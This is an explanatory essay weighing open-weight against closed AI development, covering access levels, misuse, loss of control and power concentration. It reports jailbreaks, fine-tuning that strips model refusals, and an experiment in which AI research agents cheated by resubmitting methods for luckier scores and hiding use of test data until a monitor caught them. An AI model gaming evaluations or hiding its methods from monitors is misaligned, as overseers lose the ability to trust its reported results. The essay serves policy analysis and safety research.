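# Open and closed development of powerful AI: which route carries the least risk

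## What can be open or closed, and the three routes

The debate over open and closed development of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether organisations that build powerful AI should publish their research, program code and finished models, or keep some or all of these to themselves. Powerful AI usually means systems that match or surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. Supporters of open development hold that sharing lets many people look for faults and keeps a few companies or governments from holding all the power. Supporters of closed development answer that malicious or careless people can copy whatever a developer publishes. The risks also depend partly on whether powerful AI arrives through many small improvements or one large jump. This gives three possible routes: small steps that everyone can see and copy, a sudden advance by one organisation while methods are open,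 and closed development.

The debate over open AI development is older than today's models. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) argued in *Open Source AI*, presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability), that AI designers act as agents for all of humanity and that open designs would help to keep them honest. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) contrasted a "closed approach", in which a hand-picked group works in a secret installation, with an "open approach" like that of Linux, the operating system that programmers around the world write in public. They leaned towards openness but admitted that they could not prove their case. The dispute reached a wider audience on 11 December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges.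 OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, that it would share any patents, and that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the plan made sense only if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control.

### How developers make a model, and which parts they can share

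A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers arrive at the weights in stages, rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes these stages.

Developers first collect an enormous number of examples, such as text and images from across the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. They also write the code that defines the network and its training. During pre-training, the code runs the examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that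 isn't specialised for any task. The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers may train the model on examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, tools such as web search, and often filters that block harmful requests and answers. The whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

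A developer can share or withhold each of these ingredients separately, and each is useful to recipients in a different way. Data help outsiders explain why a model produces its outputs. Training code and a written account of the methods show a rival how to build something similar, though the rival must still pay for the chips. Weights are the trained model itself, so anyone who has them can run, study and fine-tune it without paying for pre-training.

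Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so people who download a model can try to train the refusals away. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's own service and do not come with downloaded weights. Developers also cannot recall weights that other people have already copied.

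### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

People use "open" for several of these arrangements, which has muddled the debate. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, bases its main distinction on the weights. A model is open if anyone can download them and closed if the developer keeps them private. "Open source" is a stricter label. Software must meet ten criteria to qualify, and CSET would reserve the term for models that meet them too. Meta's Llama 2 did not, because of its licence. Bengio and colleagues point out that most publicly released models also come without their training data or training code. That may not matter to someone who only wants to use or alter a model, but anyone who wants to reproduce it or check what went into it needs nearly all of the missing parts.

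Bengio and colleagues arrange the possibilities in seven levels of access.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application, such as a chatbot | Closed |
| Programming access | Send requests to the model from their own software | Closed |
| Fine-tuning access | Adapt the model to their needs through the developer's service | Closed |
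| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and rerun the training as well, within the licence | Open-weight |
| Fully open | All of the above, with no limits on use | Open-weight and open-source |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Moonshot offered it as a service from 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 4 November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. However, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the biggest products must display the model's name. Because of these conditions, the model does not count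 as open source.

Besides the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on its training techniques (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*) and parts of its infrastructure code (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of K3 with much more computing power spent on the training after pre-training (The Tribune, *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the older report presumably still describes much of the newer model. Training the model again from scratch would also require the data and the chips. Most people couldn't even run it, because it has about 2.8 trillion parameters and a model of that size requires very powerful hardware (news.at, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

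Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, which means customers can send it requests but cannot download it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also gives different groups of users different access. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two earlier products made from one base model. Fable 5, which had cautious safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which lacked those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, went only to a small group of partners.

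A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training another model on the outputs that customers see, a technique called distillation. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### Openness as a vector

A developer can disclose more than models and their ingredients. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2016) called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can be more or less open in several separate respects. These include source code, science (algorithms and research insights), data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published papers but only sometimes released the accompanying code. Bostrom thought even the most open laboratory could have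 gone further, for example by installing always-on cameras and microphones so that outsiders could follow and join its meetings, or by lending staff to other groups.

Bostrom separated the dimensions because he expected sharing to have different effects in each. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them end up near the front of the race. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, since competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to hurry. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, meaning what a system can do and what its developer expects next, because it gives governments and the public time to prepare but may also spur rivals on.

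A developer can disclose a capability without releasing the model that has it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre, it then disclosed that the released model solved 81% of the problems on a cybersecurity test, while an unreleased version without the restriction solved 90.5%.

Bostrom advised treating the dimensions of openness separately only so far as openness in one reveals little about the others, and that condition can be hard to meet. A detailed paper on how to control a new kind of system reveals to rivals that the system exists and something about how it works. Still, considering the dimensions separately brings out policies that would be missed if openness were treated as a single scale. Victoria Krakovna made this point in a 2016 post for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from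 technology. Complete secrecy and complete openness both looked bad to her, but she saw hope for a compromise because no single axis connects them.

A developer's position can also change with time. Bostrom observed that a project might share its work early, when sharing does little harm, and stop as the work becomes dangerous. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not promised to share the final result. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that OpenAI could keep the science to itself.

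### The three routes

The three routes differ on two axes: whether capability arrives gradually or in a jump, and whether other organisations can copy the methods.

| | Others can copy the methods | Others cannot copy the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives in many small steps | Incremental open route | Closed route, gradual form |
| Capability arrives in one large jump | Sudden open route | Closed route, sudden form |

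The first axis is close to what writers on AI risk call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, which may be slow or fast. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives an example of a "hard takeoff" in which a system is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has outdone human scientists by 1 February. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human level, then perhaps years or decades before anything explosive. The first axis is not quite the same as takeoff, because a jump need not begin at human level.

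On the incremental open route, powerful AI arrives in many small steps, and developers publish or release each step so that others can study and copy it. Each step gives its developer only a small advantage and a short lead, which is the time before the next developer or user has the same capability. Releasing weights alone only partly meets this definition, because others get the finished model but may learn little about how to make a better one.

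On the closed route, a developer withholds both its methods and its weights so that others cannot misuse them. If a company sells access to a closed model but publishes its training methods in full, competitors can learn to build their own. Closed development can be gradual or sudden. If it is gradual, outsiders may watch a company's products improve over several years without learning how the company does it. If it is sudden, they may hear nothing until the developer announces the system or starts to use it. A closed developer could still warn the public that a jump had occurred without revealing its methods.

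On the sudden open route, one organisation makes a large jump in capability, and others can soon repeat it because methods are shared. The route can mean two different things, depending on what happens to the organisation's own advance.

The organisation may draw on shared knowledge without sharing its own. Bostrom describes a group that wins the race by adding "a single final insight" to a common stock of ideas. Such a group might keep the insight secret, which would make it closed in the one respect that decides who is ahead, even though the research around it is open. Its rivals would lack only that insight, and its lead would last until one of them found it or someone leaked it.

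Or the organisation may publish its own advance as well. In a parable in Alexander's essay, a careful researcher, Dr. Good, works out the basic principles of AI and holds off building a superintelligence until he has tested everything, but he puts his plans on the internet. Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches his machine on. Once the advance is published, rivals need only hardware, and the lead shrinks to the time they need to repeat the training, or to download the weights if those are public too. The careful developer's restraint then protects nobody, because the least careful organisation with enough chips decides how soon the system is built. If the organisation keeps the final insight private, safety depends for a while on that one group's judgement.

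### Four risks

Each route carries four risks, in different proportions. Misuse is people deliberately using an AI to cause harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control is an AI acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct, though Bengio and colleagues use the term only when nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. Pressure to cut corners on safety arises when a developer fears that a rival will overtake it, and so shortens its tests or accepts weaker safeguards. Concentration of power is a small group using AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Hibbard warned in 2008 that this danger deserved attention alongside the more familiar one of AI turning against humanity.

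Pressure to cut corners differs from the other three harms because it does no damage by itself but makes them more likely, especially loss of control. Misuse and concentration of power overlap, since a ruler who uses AI to abolish elections is misusing it. It is still useful to distinguish them by who does the harm and how they got the system. The larger worry shifts from misuse to concentration of power as the number of people who can obtain a capable model falls from many to very few.

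Bostrom groups the long-term dangers more broadly, into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and loss of control is a failure to solve it. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions AI empowers use it for the common good. Misuse and concentration of power are failures to solve this second problem. They would remain possible, and might become worse, even if the control problem were perfectly solved, because terrorists and dictators would want an AI that reliably obeys them.

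Much of the disagreement about openness comes down to which of the two problems people fear more. In 2015, OpenAI's founders talked mainly about who would hold powerful AI, and they wanted everyone to hold it. Alexander thought they had skipped the earlier problem of learning to control it. He wrote that if a villain ever managed to use a superintelligent AI for his own ends, we should cry tears of joy, because somebody would have learned to control one.

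## Incremental open development: scrutiny, adaptation and many rival AIs

Supporters of incremental open development hope that three things will happen between one small step and the next: outsiders will examine the latest system and report its faults, the public will get used to it, and rival developers will catch up, so that no single AI gets far ahead of the others. These are separate arguments, and some people who accept one reject another.

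### Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss

The argument from scrutiny goes like this:

1. The builders of a powerful AI will overlook some of its flaws, or will have reasons to keep quiet about them.
2. Outsiders who can study the system will find flaws that the builders missed or hid.
3. Somebody will correct those flaws before they cause a disaster.
4. So an AI that outsiders can study is safer than a secret one.

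Hibbard expected both dishonesty and honest mistakes inside AI projects. Agents such as elected officials and company leaders sometimes serve themselves, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they do. Hibbard counted AI designers as humanity's agents "whether they like it or not", although neither the law nor public opinion treats them that way, and he thought the stakes would make the temptation to cheat intense. Hibbard (2016) returned to the point in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, where he responded to Alexander's parable of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral by asking how anybody would know that Dr. Good really is good. His example was Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because trade secrecy protected the code.

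To guard against honest mistakes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed designing an AI together with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. Hibbard doubted that anyone could produce such a proof, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and the researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve there. Without a proof, Hibbard thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Even with one, people would still need to check it for errors, which are common in proposed proofs, and confirm that the actual design met its conditions.

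Goertzel and Pitt based their version of the argument on "Linus's law", a software development saying named after the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They held that closed projects rarely get criticism as thorough as public code gets, and that outside theorists cannot find a specific flaw in a design they have never seen. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel added that commercial goals, even harmless ones, steer a company's staff towards some questions and away from others, so they overlook certain risks. He also said the argument fails if powerful AI comes from one simple trick, because there is then a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. In his view, a large group of contributors helps most when the system is large, complicated and takes years to assemble.

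None of this is strong evidence about powerful AI. Hibbard's evidence came from Vis5D, a 3D data visualization program that he released as open source in 1989. His fears about the release never came true and strangers were surprisingly helpful, but he called the experience anecdotal. A fault in a graphics program also does little harm before someone finds it. Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could rigorously weigh their reasons for openness against the risk of terrorists copying an open project.

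Bostrom replied that secrecy stops outsiders from making an AI more capable as well as from making it safer. If openness speeds up both kinds of work equally, safety does not catch up with capability, and the world has less time to prepare.

Bostrom then argued that safety might gain more because optimism and groupthink distort beliefs about safety more than beliefs about capability, which makes an outside opinion more valuable there. A developer who overrates a system's abilities soon finds out, because the system fails at the task, but one who overrates its safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. He compared this to the dispute between flu researchers who make viruses more transmissible in order to study them and the epidemiologists who question whether they should. He also suggested that outsiders might care more about safety than insiders do, since everyone benefits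 from it and no single company can keep the profit.

Bostrom noted limits to both points. Volunteers may prefer capability work because it shows off their skill or is more fun. Safety researchers already tend to publish, so extra openness may help them less than it helps everyone else. An unusually conscientious group might do worse by letting in less careful outsiders, though most groups probably consider themselves unusually conscientious.

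Another objection is that Linus's law fits Goertzel and Pitt's own open-source project, OpenCog, better than it fits a downloaded neural network. Programmers can read source code because other people wrote it line by line, for reasons they can reconstruct. A model's weights are not written this way, and nobody can simply read off from them what the model has learned or what it will do in a new situation. Outsiders can still learn about the model through experiments, by running it, changing it and watching what happens inside.

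Scrutiny also depends on people actually examining the models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to models that anyone can alter. They reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one family's evaluations used all four approaches, while most used none.

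Once someone finds a flaw, it is easier to correct in a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but each person who runs a copy decides whether to switch. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can catch some serious faults just by using a product.

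### Open weights as a tool for safety research

Research using downloaded models better supports the scrutiny argument. In a CSET study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They found that 258 needed the weights in some way. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used the closed models GPT-4, Claude 3 and GPT-3. In nearly all of these, researchers only sent the model prompts and studied its answers. Eight papers involved fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's service, and Miller and colleagues had to search for those separately.

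Some of the 258 papers are plainly safety research. One team found that small edits to one layer of a network could make it give misaligned answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Another made images that let an attacker control a model's output more than 80% of the time. Researchers in Singapore located layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that matter for safety and edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safeguards.

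Much of the other work made models cheaper to run or more capable, as one would expect from Bostrom's reply. Two thirds of the papers fine-tuned a model, often to improve it at a subject such as mathematics, chemistry or Chinese, and 27% compressed one to run on smaller machines. A 2022 paper modified GPT-2 to process long texts faster and with less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample used its technique. The figures can't show whether safety or capability gained more from open weights, because Miller and colleagues sampled research of every kind. They also left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 258 papers can't be used to estimate what share of research needs weights.

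A closed developer could support a good deal of safety research without publishing anything. How much depends on the kind of work:

| Research | What it needs | Could controlled access do? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for bias, flattery or willingness to help with crimes | Sending prompts | Yes |
| Seeing how new examples change a model's behaviour | Fine-tuning | Partly, through a developer's fine-tuning service |
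| Inventing a training method that makes a model more honest | Control over the training code | Only if the developer runs outsiders' code |
| Finding which parts of a network produce a behaviour | A view of the weights and internal activity | Only with far deeper access than commercial services give |
| Repeating an experiment years later | The same version of the model | Only if the developer keeps old versions running |
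| Tracing a behaviour to its source in training | Training data as well as weights | Only if the developer also opens its data, which most open-weight developers do not do |

According to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted one 512-megabyte file of examples and a handful of settings, and reported three measures of progress but nothing about what changed inside the model. They think developers could offer much more access and hold back mainly to protect trade secrets and revenue. So the present need for open weights is partly a result of commercial choices. But developers can also refuse access, and the scrutiny argument was partly about developers with something to hide. Open weights let researchers study a model without the developer's permission.

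Researchers who download a model can also keep their copy, whereas closed developers retire old versions, after which nobody can check the experiments that used them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises scientists to use open-weight models whenever they can, and advises reviewers to reject studies of closed models that do not deal with such problems. It makes an exception for studies of the closed model itself. That exception covers a lot of safety research, because the most capable models are closed, and a fault in one of them may be absent from every model that outsiders can download. Open-weight releases near the frontier reduce this problem. Casper and colleagues report that independent researchers began safety work on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, that they could not otherwise have done on a system of nearly that ability.

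A large experiment from August 2026 illustrates what small open models make possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as safety researchers. The agents ran on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve open-weight models such as Gemma-2-2B and Olmo-3-7B, which have roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on reducing ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks.

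For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. A monitoring program, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. Each approved method was used to train the model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public tests.

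The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, would have closed 75% of the gap (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method had to improve the score on every test or its total was zero, so an agent could not win by tuning a model to the easiest test. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its mathematics or its ability to follow instructions.

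Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, and Anthropic says the agents beat it by 20%.

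The comparison with humans favours the agents in other ways too. Chen and colleagues gathered 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise an idea. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so lucky measurement inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the result as a way of supplying promising methods for people to refine. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and some hid their use of test data.

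All of these attempts changed a model's weights, so prompt-only access would have been useless. The small models were cheap enough to retrain repeatedly, and because the models and the experiment's code are public, a university group can repeat the work or check it for mistakes. But the agents depended on a closed model. In a final trial, Anthropic had agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. In 60 hours they closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial required access to the weights, but the weights didn't have to be open because Anthropic already had them. A developer could in principle let outsiders do the same kind of work by running their training programs on its own computers and returning only the scores.

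The experiment also covered only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for any test to catch, and that it did not check whether the improvements last through long periods of further training on other tasks. Loss of control is most worrying where good tests are missing, and in those cases the argument for scrutiny still depends on someone thinking to look for the failure.

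### Small steps give society time to adapt

A second case for the route is about everyone else, rather than researchers:

1. Each new system is only slightly more capable than the last.
2. People can see what it does, including the harm it does.
3. They can recover from that harm.
4. They adjust their laws, habits and defences before the next system arrives.
5. So society is prepared for powerful AI by the time it exists.

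In 2008 Hibbard expected the public to get to know AI through voice assistants and household robots long before it matched human intelligence, and he thought the experience would start a serious political debate. He allowed further years or decades after AI reached human level, because a system would have to learn by interacting with the world. He thought democratic governments, with more resources than anyone else, would have time to respond. In 2016 he added that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that few institutions could build it and none could easily hide it.

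Openness about capabilities helps people to plan. Bostrom expected it to produce better forecasts of control problems and more spending on solutions where they were most needed. But he pointed out that this benefit requires only information about a project's plans and what its systems can do, not technical details or code. A closed company that sells a slightly better chatbot every few months, and is honest about what the chatbot can do, gives the public much the same chance to adapt as an open one would. The argument supports gradual progress and candid reporting much more than it supports publishing methods or weights.

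Closed models currently show what open ones will soon be able to do. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at about a year, using 2025 data and an index that combines 39 tests of general ability. The figures measure different things, so they do not show that the gap has halved. On either estimate, people have some months to prepare after a closed developer reveals a capability and before anyone can download it. If every developer openly released each step immediately, people would lose this warning and have only the time between steps to adapt.

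The argument also needs each step to have small effects, which is a stronger condition than a small change in design or test scores. Alexander illustrated the difference on Slate Star Codex with a made-up scale of animal intelligence, based on how much evolutionary work each level took. Nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Lions often ate *Homo erectus*, while modern humans, only a tenth of a point higher, pass laws to protect lions. A developer might see moving an AI from 99.9 to 100 as a minor update.

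With open weights, the size of a step is also hard to know at release, because other people later fine-tune the model, combine it with other models and connect it to new tools. The developer can test some of these combinations beforehand, but not all of them.

The harms are also not always visible. In 2016, Hibbard most feared social manipulation, in which AI systems slip persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure. He wanted transparency because he believed people could resist such manipulation once they saw it. But if they don't notice it, developing AI in small steps only gives them more time to get used to it. A model that behaves well during tests and badly elsewhere would cause the same problem, since people would learn from experience to trust it.

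Finally, people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Alexander imagined scientists who discover how to build a nuclear bomb out of car parts and post the instructions to every household, so that no country can monopolise the weapon. If anyone assembles it slightly wrong, it destroys the hemisphere. Nothing developers have openly released so far is remotely that dangerous. The adaptation argument fits the systems people have lived with up to now, but it gets weaker as the worst harm a single copy could do increases.

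### Many AIs check one another

OpenAI's founders offered the most ambitious argument for openness when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed them in 2015. Elon Musk said that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether this wouldn't help a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman replied that humans already contain their villains because most people are good, and that he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of one AI vastly stronger than everything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to oppose it. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

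1. If developers share their work, there will be many AIs of similar strength.
2. Most of them will serve people who mean well.
3. Together, they can stop any AI or user that tries to do great harm.
4. So no single villain or malfunction can cause a catastrophe.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it covers both misuse and loss of control. Alexander accepted that a slow takeoff would probably produce many AIs of roughly equal ability. Hibbard supported openness but disagreed with this prediction. He thought the first human-level systems would need too much computing power for more than a few institutions to build them, and that the early ones would then pull ahead because they could use their intelligence to earn money and buy more intelligence with it. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world even without a fast takeoff, and he wanted transparency so that the public could oversee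 them. His case for open designs therefore doesn't depend on a balance of power among many AIs.

Bostrom objected that many AIs might all go wrong together. If they are copies or slight variations of one design, they may share a flaw in their controls, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can reuse each other's code instead of writing their own. Suppose three AIs watch a fourth, and each misses one dangerous act in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same act one time in a thousand, but if they have the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in ten, which is no better than a single watcher.

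Today's models share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, and two versions of Meta's Llama built on the same language model did so 97% of the time.

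These numbers are only indirect evidence, because wrong forecasts and wrong test answers are not control flaws. They also don't show that openness causes the shared errors. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from three closed developers and their errors are still correlated, so closed development has not produced independent AIs either. The two Llama models do illustrate Bostrom's mechanism, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fault in a popular open model can spread to everything people build on it. Bostrom judged the net effect on diversity unclear, because openness may bring in more developers while making their systems more alike.

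AI systems can already do some of the checking that Altman had in mind. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 caught others cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but says this may not hold for future models. Anthropic supplied both the agents and the monitor, so the checking did not depend on rivalry between developers. Bostrom noted that if having many AIs helps with control, a single developer could balance their strengths more carefully than competing developers could, although AIs from one developer might be more alike.

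Even if the AIs were different from one another, having many of them would not ensure that they acted in humanity's interest. Bostrom's analogy was with the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. Modern humans were numerous and constantly competed with each other, but that did little to help the other species survive. Altman's comparison assumes that the AIs are like the law-abiding majority of a society that includes us, but if nobody has solved the control problem, we may be more like the other hominids.

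A balance between AIs could also break down. One might make a discovery that puts it too far ahead for the others to catch up, or they might interact in ways that nobody intended. Bostrom's example was the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when simple trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. More sophisticated systems could fail together in stranger ways, and they might cooperate in ways that humans cannot.

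Bostrom thought the argument would work if different developers gave their AIs different goals and no AI or alliance of AIs was strong enough to seize control. The AIs would then compete to offer people good terms, much as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under laws that a stronger state enforces, and it is not obvious who would enforce laws on the AIs. Without such a state, Bostrom thought a closer comparison might be 17th-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and human populations as the small principalities that hoped to survive by joining the winning side.

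## Misuse after release: attackers, defenders and safeguards

Altman hoped that the many people who use AI well would restrain the few who don't. How hard those few are to restrain depends on the kind of model they can get. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it unobserved, and nobody can take the copy back. Most of the case against open weights is based on this difference.

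### What a developer gives up along with the weights

A company that sells access to a model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, block certain answers, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes an example. Anthropic discovered that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests went through a system it oversees.

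After a release, the developer no longer sees how people use the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models, count this among the main misuse risks. They add that people who run a model themselves can remove the hidden marks that help platforms recognise AI-made text and pictures.

People who download a model can also train away its refusals, and one person with the skill to do this can share the altered copy with everyone else. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version like this. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for such versions. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident, too. Removing refusals matters more as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues,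 compared models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities grew with size.

Finally, a developer that is unsure whether to release a model's weights has a reason to wait, because it can release them later but can't take them back. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of tests and security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If testers need more than two weeks to find a problem, people will already have copied the model.

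Closed models can also be tricked into giving dangerous help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, whereas an altered copy of an open model keeps working.

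Hardware requirements give some protection for now. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter, so they expect well-resourced groups to be the main danger at the frontier. But an attacker could pay a hosting company to run the model, which needn't cost much. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, compared with about $85 for a similar closed model. A hosting company could monitor its customers as Anthropic does, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

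### Marginal risk and the release of gpt-oss

None of this shows that a particular release is dangerous. Releasing a model changes little if textbooks, search engines and older open models already explain the same things equally well. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

OpenAI applied this idea before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually tested whether the version they planned to release would refuse harmful requests, even though a determined attacker will alter that version first. So they took the role of an attacking group with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

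They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it specialist data and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

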